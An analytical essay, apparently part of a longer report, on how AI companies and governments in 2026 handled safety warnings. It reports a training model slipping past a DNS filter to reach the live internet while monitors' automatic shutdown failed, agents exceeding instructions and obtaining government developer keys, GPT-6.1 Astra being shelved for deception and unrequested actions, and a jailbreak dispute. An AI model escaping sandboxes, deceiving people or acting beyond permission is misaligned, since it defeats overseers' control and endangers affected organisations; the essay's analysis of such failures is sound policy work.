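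OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, even though the evidence had become worse. The company had earlier said that the model might meet the Critical threshold, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says that it does. In the meantime, OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harmful use. It released the model first to a limited set of organizations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got access to its strongest hacking abilities. The bad news delayed the release somewhat and changed its conditions.

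The next pause began with a failure of the new safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. The company's new rules gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss an alert.

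OpenAI stopped that run. It then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to its statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades that followed the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

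OpenAI dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days, but the complete halt may have been shorter. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided on the complete halt hours after disclosing, on Friday 25 September, that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. In one case the agents had found developer keys for a Department of Education site, although they gathered only public data. If the complete halt began on 25 September, it lasted about six days.

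OpenAI may have needed five days to understand the gap and realize that other runs were exposed to it, or it may have acted when it did because the news about government websites was about to make it look careless. The company's explanation mentions only the gap. That explanation is plausible, because a gap in a shared filter is a reason to stop everything that relies on the filter, but the same reason already applied on 20 September.

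When OpenAI resumed frontier training, it had tightened its security and barred internet access for that training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. These changes were substantive. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It also went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had expected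 the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

The two facts are probably related. Taking initiative makes a model more useful when people leave it to work alone, but taking too much makes it more dangerous. So the fault lay in the ability that was supposed to sell the model, and OpenAI couldn't have fixed it by withholding one feature, as it had withheld Astra's hacking skills.

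This is the clearest sign that OpenAI kept the promise it made after the sycophancy episode. In April 2025 it released a small update despite a problem with the model's behavior, but 17 months later it stopped a major one because of such problems. Still, circumstances made the right decision easier. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, so customers already had a very capable model. Journalists and lawmakers were watching the company closely, and a deceptive model would have been especially bad to release that autumn. By late November, OpenAI was already adding a model from the next version, GPT-6.2, to ChatGPT.

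### Measured results, public incidents and cheap delays

The table compares the cases. Outside attention is judged as of the time of each decision. The sycophantic update appears twice because OpenAI made two decisions about it.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Who held it | Cost of acting | Outside attention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Complaints about rushed tests | Safety staff | Missing a launch date just before a rival's event | Little | Disregarded, on the employees' account |
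| GPT-4o update, before release | Testers' impressions | Expert testers, then those who decided on the release | A short delay to a minor update | None | Disregarded |
| GPT-4o update, after release | User feedback and usage data | OpenAI and the public | Returning to the old version | High | Acted on within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Tests that could not rule out danger | Anthropic | Extra security and some blocked questions, with no delay | Little | Acted on |
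| Mythos, spring 2026 | Measured hacking ability | Anthropic | Lost sales of its best model | Little before the announcement | Acted on |
| Long-running model, by July 2026 | Failures during internal use | OpenAI | Less use by its own staff | None | Acted on |
| August pause and Astra, 2026 | A public attack and a preliminary test result | OpenAI, and the public for the attack | Two weeks of training, delayed research, more computing | High | Partly acted on |
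| September pause, 2026 | An escape during training | OpenAI's monitors and staff | Up to 11 days of frontier work | High | Acted on |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed tests of behavior | OpenAI's safety staff | A canceled release, with a recent model on sale | High | Acted on |

Both warnings that OpenAI disregarded came from people who were uneasy but could not point to a result. Whenever a company in the table had a test result or a recorded failure, it acted on it. Kunda's work on motivated reasoning offers an explanation, since a number leaves less room for wishful interpretation than an impression does. A number is also more likely to reach the top of an organization intact.

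But the public record probably exaggerates how reliably companies act on measurements. If a model fails a test and managers explain the result away, outsiders may never hear of it, whereas a company that cancels a release has to give some reason. Before the Hugging Face attack, staff let the tests continue despite recorded alerts, and people learned about the alerts only because the attack became public.

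Companies can clearly act without a public incident. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 and restricted Mythos without one, and OpenAI paused its long-running model before the Hugging Face incident became public. But both times OpenAI halted frontier training, the halt followed or coincided with a public incident. When companies acted on test results alone, their research mostly continued at full speed. Companies may give up research time only after a public incident, or they may be responding to escapes, which are stronger evidence than tests and also tend to become public. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

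Low cost made action easier in several of the cases but did not guarantee it. Holding back the sycophantic update would have been among the cheapest measures in the table, yet OpenAI released it. With Mythos, Anthropic gave up sales before most people had heard of the danger, which counts against the view that companies act only when caution is cheap or when the public is watching.

The August pause is hard to explain with the simple version of the race model, in which a company that is not comfortably ahead should keep going. OpenAI was not comfortably ahead at the time. Semafor describes it as trying to regain the initiative, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. The pause fits better with the version in which an unsafe team bears its own risk, because another attack like the one on Hugging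 Face would have hurt OpenAI far more than Anthropic. These cases therefore give only limited reassurance about dangers that no one could trace to one company, or that would harm everyone together.

### Restraint as publicity

A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of a text generator called GPT-2 because of possible misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The suspicion has persisted. Constellation Research ran the headline "Real worry or marketing?" when Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into three companies' systems.

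The launch of Astra gives the sceptics some evidence. On a single day, OpenAI presented it as its first model to reach the Critical level, the most capable it had broadly released, and the start of a new era. A limited release can also make a product look exclusive, and companies under political pressure benefit from appearing able to regulate themselves. The August changes came as OpenAI and other developers faced increased scrutiny, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

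The companies answer that restraint takes money and can put them behind competitors. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the cost of its new monitoring. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it also says that its pause in training and evaluation puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

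The cost of OpenAI's pauses is a better argument than its sincerity against the suspicion that it paused for attention, because a company that wanted only attention could get it without giving up two weeks of training. But OpenAI has not published what the pauses cost, so outsiders have to take its word that the cost was high. The two pauses together interrupted its frontier training for at most about 25 days, although its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

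Two details of OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fit poorly with the idea that restraint is mainly publicity. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, and the stated reason, that the model deceived people and exceeded its instructions, is unlikely to attract customers. In the sycophancy episode, by contrast, OpenAI explained its mistake at length, but the update was already a big news story, and Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

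A company can want both to prevent harm and to get credit for doing so, and the credit may help by offsetting some of what the company loses by delaying a release. But its caution may then depend on who is watching. Customers and journalists can compare a release with the company's earlier promises, but they cannot see training runs or internal tests. OpenAI's models escaped during such work in both July and September.

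## What happens to employees who object

Employees who object to what they see at an AI company can leave or speak up. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about a decline in quality, and would complain the loudest, are often the first to leave. He gave the example of Nigeria's railways, which kept providing poor service after their most demanding customers had switched to trucks. The state covered the lost revenue, and managers no longer had to hear those customers' complaints.

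A safety team can change in the same way. Suppose that two of its ten members put the chance of a disaster at 30%, three at 10% and five at 2%, for an average of 10%. If the two most worried members resign, the average falls to 5%. An executive who then asks the team will get an estimate half as high as before, though nothing about the model has changed.

Hirschman did not conclude that people should always stay, because managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave. Experienced AI researchers are also hard to replace. But resigning would not protect them from a global catastrophe, so a researcher who fears one may stay to prevent the worst, and may feel more obliged to stay as the company behaves worse. This sense of duty can keep a useful critic at the company, or give someone a respectable excuse for never leaving.

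### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers had told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She said she would arrange to leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, said the paper had ignored relevant research. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest, and Google's chief executive apologized for the distrust the episode had caused. The company later changed how it reviewed research and handled such departures. It also fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

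Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that it had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team and later that month set up a board committee on safety.

Leike then joined Anthropic, which began in 2021 when its founders quit OpenAI (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). These departures fit Hirschman's argument closely, since they took some of OpenAI's most safety-minded staff to a competitor. They also strengthened that competitor, which may have intensified the race.

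Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month before Leike because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from mentioning it. Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity clause. Within days OpenAI said it would not take anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from their promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

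OpenAI acted on this complaint much faster than on Leike's. The company lost little by dropping the clause, which would have been hard to defend in public. Because of the agreements, if former employees didn't criticize OpenAI before May 2024, that is weak evidence that they had no criticisms.

### Departures in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February. Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team, wrote in a letter that "the world is in peril". Gizmodo also quotes him as writing that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Anthropic did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. In the quoted passages, Sharma names no decision that he thought was wrong, so it is hard to know what Anthropic should have done. The company dropped its pledge to pause later that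 month, but nothing shows that this was connected to his departure.

Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a New York Times essay that objected to advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared they would give the company a reason to manipulate people who had confided in the chatbot. OpenAI had already said that advertisers would not influence the model's answers. Her warning was narrower than Sharma's and easier to act on, but OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

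The most widely read resignation came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

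Coxon's warning was more a forecast than a report of misconduct. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that it would have to cut corners later. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so his warning cost him money, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

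Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly supported him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Hubinger and Coxon seem to have disagreed mainly about whether staying could help.

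Anthropic gave no corporate response at first. Four days after Coxon's announcement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the attack on Hugging Face, and did not list the resignation as a reason. His three-step plan for the whole industry probably took longer than four days to prepare, so Coxon may have affected its timing more than its content.

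On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests above safety. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and stood by its decision.

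All three had been posting regularly about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). This is consistent with retaliation, but people who post about safety are also the most likely to work with outside evaluators, and so to face such an accusation. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information these three had mishandled mattered a great deal (quoted by the Chinese technology site ifanr in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信*, 2026; roughly, "A resignation letter from an OpenAI veteran"). OpenAI did not say in its statement what kind of information it was. Even if the dismissals were fair, colleagues who could not see the evidence may have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

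Two days later, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and supervised the safety reports for 12 launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one mistake from causing a disaster.

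OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026). Much of this had begun before Robinson's essay, and in the previous two weeks the company had also paused its frontier training and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. These steps are evidence that OpenAI does not ignore its failures, but they don't address Robinson's objection to the practice of waiting for failures and then repairing them.

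### Staff who spoke up and stayed

Many more employees have spoken up than have quit. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people who worked at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". This was a request for the ability to slow down later. Some headlines, including ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), overstated it as a call for a slowdown.

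akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Coxon and Wang were among them. Since hundreds of other OpenAI employees also signed, Wang's signature alone is unlikely to explain her dismissal. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267, were anonymous, so some employees may have thought it risky to sign even a letter that their bosses supported.

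Their bosses also signed the letter, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. It was a joint appeal by staff and management to the government, and it committed no company to anything. A skeptic could call this a way of postponing the decision. The signatories' defense is that one company slowing down alone may achieve little, and they wanted the government to help solve that problem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing mechanisms for this without waiting for the government. In his September essay, Amodei linked his plan to the letter and took one step on behalf of Anthropic alone.

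In July staff and executives had agreed on what a government should do, but by November they disagreed about what their own companies should give up. More than two dozen sources told *Scoop* about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, where many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe to release (Mills, 2026). Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

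OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic was right that internal models can be unsafe, because the ones that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. But its reply does not address the objection of those who wanted training to stop.

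### What resignations are evidence of

People who resign in protest are usually more worried than the colleagues who stay, and can better afford to leave. After Robinson's essay, some commenters demanded that anyone who leaves an AI company over conscience disclose how much equity they hold and have sold. That information would be useful, but wealth mainly makes it easier to leave and is weak evidence about whether the warning is correct. The people who stay are also a selected group, and they have a financial reason to think staying is right.

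Suppose a company has 100 safety staff. Each has a 2% chance of resigning publicly in a given year if the company is careful, and a 6% chance if it is careless. At least one person will resign in 87% of years at the careful company and in almost every year at the careless one. An outsider who thinks the two equally likely, and hears only that somebody has resigned, should raise the probability of carelessness from 50% to 53%. Hearing that exactly six people resigned should raise it to 94%, provided they decided independently.

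Published counts of safety-related departures are rough. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls Coxon's resignation "at least the fifth" notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. The article does not define "notable", combines resignations with a letter, and leaves out Kokotajlo. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate includes a starting number, but it came from one former employee and did not compare the loss with normal turnover in other teams. A better count would define a safety-related departure in advance, list every case, and apply the same rules to staff outside safety.

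The size of the audience is even weaker evidence. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's very similar one. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since public opinion had turned against AI data centers between the two posts. Repetition can also make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true.

Agreement between people with different jobs is better evidence. Leike complained in 2024 that products came before safety. Two employees complained in 2026 about unmonitored tests, and executives answered that testing had to move fast. Robinson then wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. These accounts are not fully independent, because former colleagues talk and read each other's posts. But they span more than two years, and the executives' reply is on record. Together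 they make a fairly strong case that production pressure has weakened safety work at OpenAI. The case against Anthropic is weaker, because Sharma gave no example in the passages quoted and Coxon said he had not seen one.

Resignations add little to the forecasts of catastrophe that current employees already make openly. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is close to that, though other researchers' are far lower. Employees are much better placed to tell outsiders whether a company follows its own rules, but most public resignation statements have included few such details. Confidentiality agreements may partly explain this.

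### Legal protection for warnings

Whether employees can safely give details of their concerns depends partly on the law. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken a rule, whereas many warnings about AI concern plans that are lawful but may be dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it covers some of these warnings.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
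|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | Public authorities, or someone at the company with power to investigate |
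| The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff and contractors of public companies | Suspected fraud on shareholders or a breach of securities rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, for the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public |

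Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This could help because employees learn to stop giving warnings when theirs go unanswered.

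The act does not cover contractors or most employees. A researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, would probably not qualify unless managing risk was also part of the job. The act does not protect posts on social media or interviews with journalists. It also does not list outside safety organizations as permitted recipients, so it probably would not have protected the three researchers if they did what OpenAI alleges. Nobody expected the problem with GPT-4o to kill 50 people, so the act would not have protected the testers who felt that the model was slightly off either.

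Federal law offers less protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger that a company has failed to address, even if the company has broken no law. The bill was still in committee at the start of 2026. Existing federal protection depends on which rule a company may have broken. Anthropic's stock market listing in the autumn of 2026 brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but an employee who used that law would have to argue that the company had misled its shareholders about a danger, not just that the danger existed.

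The European directive also covers only reports of a breach of the law, but the AI Act makes a breach easier to find. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so going ahead with a dangerous plan without taking these steps may be unlawful. The directive also protects people who go public if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent, or if they reported the breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time.

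British law has gone further since 1998 by protecting workers who report a danger even if they can't show that anyone has broken the law. They must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting this is in the public interest. An employee of Google DeepMind in London who warned a manager about a lawful but dangerous training run could therefore have a better claim than a colleague doing the same work in California.

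## How governments respond to warnings about AI

A law that protects employees who report a danger to the authorities helps only if the authorities act on the report. Officials have some of the same reasons as executives to disbelieve unwelcome news, and most know less about the technology. Three groups of economists have studied how officials respond to evidence, though none used warnings about AI.

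### Experiments on officials

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people connected with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Participants estimated how much a hypothetical program, such as cash payments to families, would raise school enrollment. Vivalt and Coville then showed them results that were, at random, two percentage points better or worse than they had expected, and asked for a new estimate.

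The size of each person's response is the number k in this equation:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate).

Someone who expected an effect of 3 points, saw a result of 5 and changed their estimate to 4 moved halfway to the result, so their k is 0.5. Good and bad news were equally far from what people expected, so k should have been the same for both, but it was about 0.17 higher for good news. This result is somewhat fragile. Many answers implied a k below 0 or above 1, and when Vivalt and Coville excluded them, the gap shrank to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant.

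In one study, policymakers began with higher and more confident estimates than researchers, although they knew the research less well. But the two groups did not differ significantly in bias, so the study does not show that policymakers process evidence worse than researchers do.

Participants also paid too little attention to how precise the results were. In a simulation based on these answers, a typical participant who had seen six studies would overestimate a program's effect by about 9%, and the range of effects they considered plausible would be 31% too narrow. The narrow range may matter more for warnings, because an overconfident official may have ruled out a disaster that has a 4% chance of happening, and under the cost-loss rule that chance can justify an expensive precaution.

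*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found little sign of a preference for good news among 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors. About a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers caution that their test for a good-news preference was imprecise, so the two studies may not conflict.

They also ran a larger experiment to test whether mayors act on research. At a convention attended by the mayors of 1,818 municipalities, they invited a random 881 to a session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. When they checked 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors came, so being invited raised it by about 4 points on average. Reminder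 letters are cheap and bring in money, so sending them is about the easiest advice a mayor could receive. Acting on a warning about AI usually costs money and has no visible benefit if it works.

Governments often fail to act even on their own evidence. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials in which 30 US cities had tested ways of wording letters and e-mails to residents. The cities adopted only 27% of the ideas they had tested. Whether an idea had worked made little difference, as they adopted 10 of the 33 that had clearly worked and 10 of the 40 that had not. They were much more likely to adopt changes to messages they already sent (14 of 21) than new messages (6 of 52). The researchers think the main reason is organizational inertia, since a change to an existing letter goes out with the next mailing, but someone has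 to start sending a new one.

If this holds for warnings, a government will respond faster when an agency already has a suitable tool than when it has to create one, almost regardless of how strong the evidence is.

### Warnings as attempts at persuasion

Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, propose treating a warning as an attempt to persuade someone. Critics usually blame a lack of political will when a government fails to act on a warning, but the attempt can also fail because of the relationship between source and recipient, the political context or the kind of conflict. Christoph Meyer came to doubt the common claim that leaders had ignored plentiful good warnings of wars and massacres, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019).

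Meyer and Otto (2016) argue in *How to warn* that people should distinguish signs of danger from warnings. By that distinction, the employees' e-mails about unmonitored tests were a warning, but much of what OpenAI's staff had before the Hugging Face attack was only signs, because nobody had told the leaders what those signs meant.

The theory also implies that the remedy depends on why a warning failed. If the recipient lacks will, only pressure or a new recipient will help, but if persuasion failed, the sender could find a more trusted messenger or ask for something the recipient is able to do. *Warning about War* (2019) applies the theory to only four conflicts (Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine), covering the responses of three governments and three international organizations. With so few conflicts and several factors, the theory can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. It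 also addresses which warnings succeed rather than which are accurate, and a trusted source can persuade a government of something false.

### From open letters to competitiveness, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. No government ordered a pause. Shortly before Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. That month Britain founded an AI Safety Institute to test models, and the United States announced an institute of its own. Both governments partly acted on the warning by giving themselves ways to learn more about the danger, but they left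 companies free to keep building models.

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, and in June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government's AI plan that summer called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", in a passage quoted by the law firm Spencer Fane.

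The evidence of danger had not weakened, and AI had progressed faster than most experts expected. But the new recipients of the warning cared more about staying ahead of China, which is the kind of influence Meyer and colleagues describe. On the response scale, the US government weakened the warning by narrowing it to national security threats. The renaming makes the change look larger than it was, because the testing continued. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had been submitting models for voluntary government tests since 2024, and many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026.

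### The American executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical analysis by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the government's change of course to that announcement. By late May the White House had an executive order ready and had invited AI executives to the signing, which it then abruptly postponed. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

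The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and to help the government select those partners. The order explicitly barred using these provisions to create a mandatory license. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully impose one unless an existing statute or a new act of Congress authorized it.

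The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length of access could greatly affect whether testers find a flaw. If they need 40 days on average to find a certain flaw, and are equally likely to find it on any day, they have about a 30% chance of finding it within 14 days, 53% within 30 days and 89% within 90 days.

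On the response scale, the government partly acted on the warning about Mythos. It accepted that the danger was real but chose a smaller measure than its own staff had drafted. It also accepted only the danger from hacking. Under the test, a model that was good at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model.

The order may also have reduced what the public learns about test results. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order.

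### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department went much further. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company, from using Mythos 5, a model for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5, a general model with safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

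The two sides disagree about what the government knew. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic understood the method to be essentially asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

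*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a different account from David Sacks, a technology investor who had been the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, which was serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it stood to lose money if the government took the warning seriously. That makes the warning more credible, and it may help explain why officials responded so much faster than they had to any open letter.

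Under the cost-loss rule, whether the shutdown was reasonable depends mostly on how much of the loss it would have prevented. In an invented example, the shutdown costs $500 million and a successful cyberattack would cost $20 billion. If attackers could get help with the attack only from Anthropic's models, and the shutdown would prevent 90% of the loss, it would be worthwhile if the probability of a successful attack were above 2.8%. If they could get nearly the same help from GPT-5.5, and the shutdown would prevent only 5% of the loss, the probability would have to exceed 50%. Anthropic did not deny that the jailbreak worked, but the example shows that the comparison with other models mattered more.

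The government could have made that comparison before acting. It was developing a test of hacking ability, but the test was not due until August. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. The danger may still have been large, but the poor process leaves outsiders no way to check.

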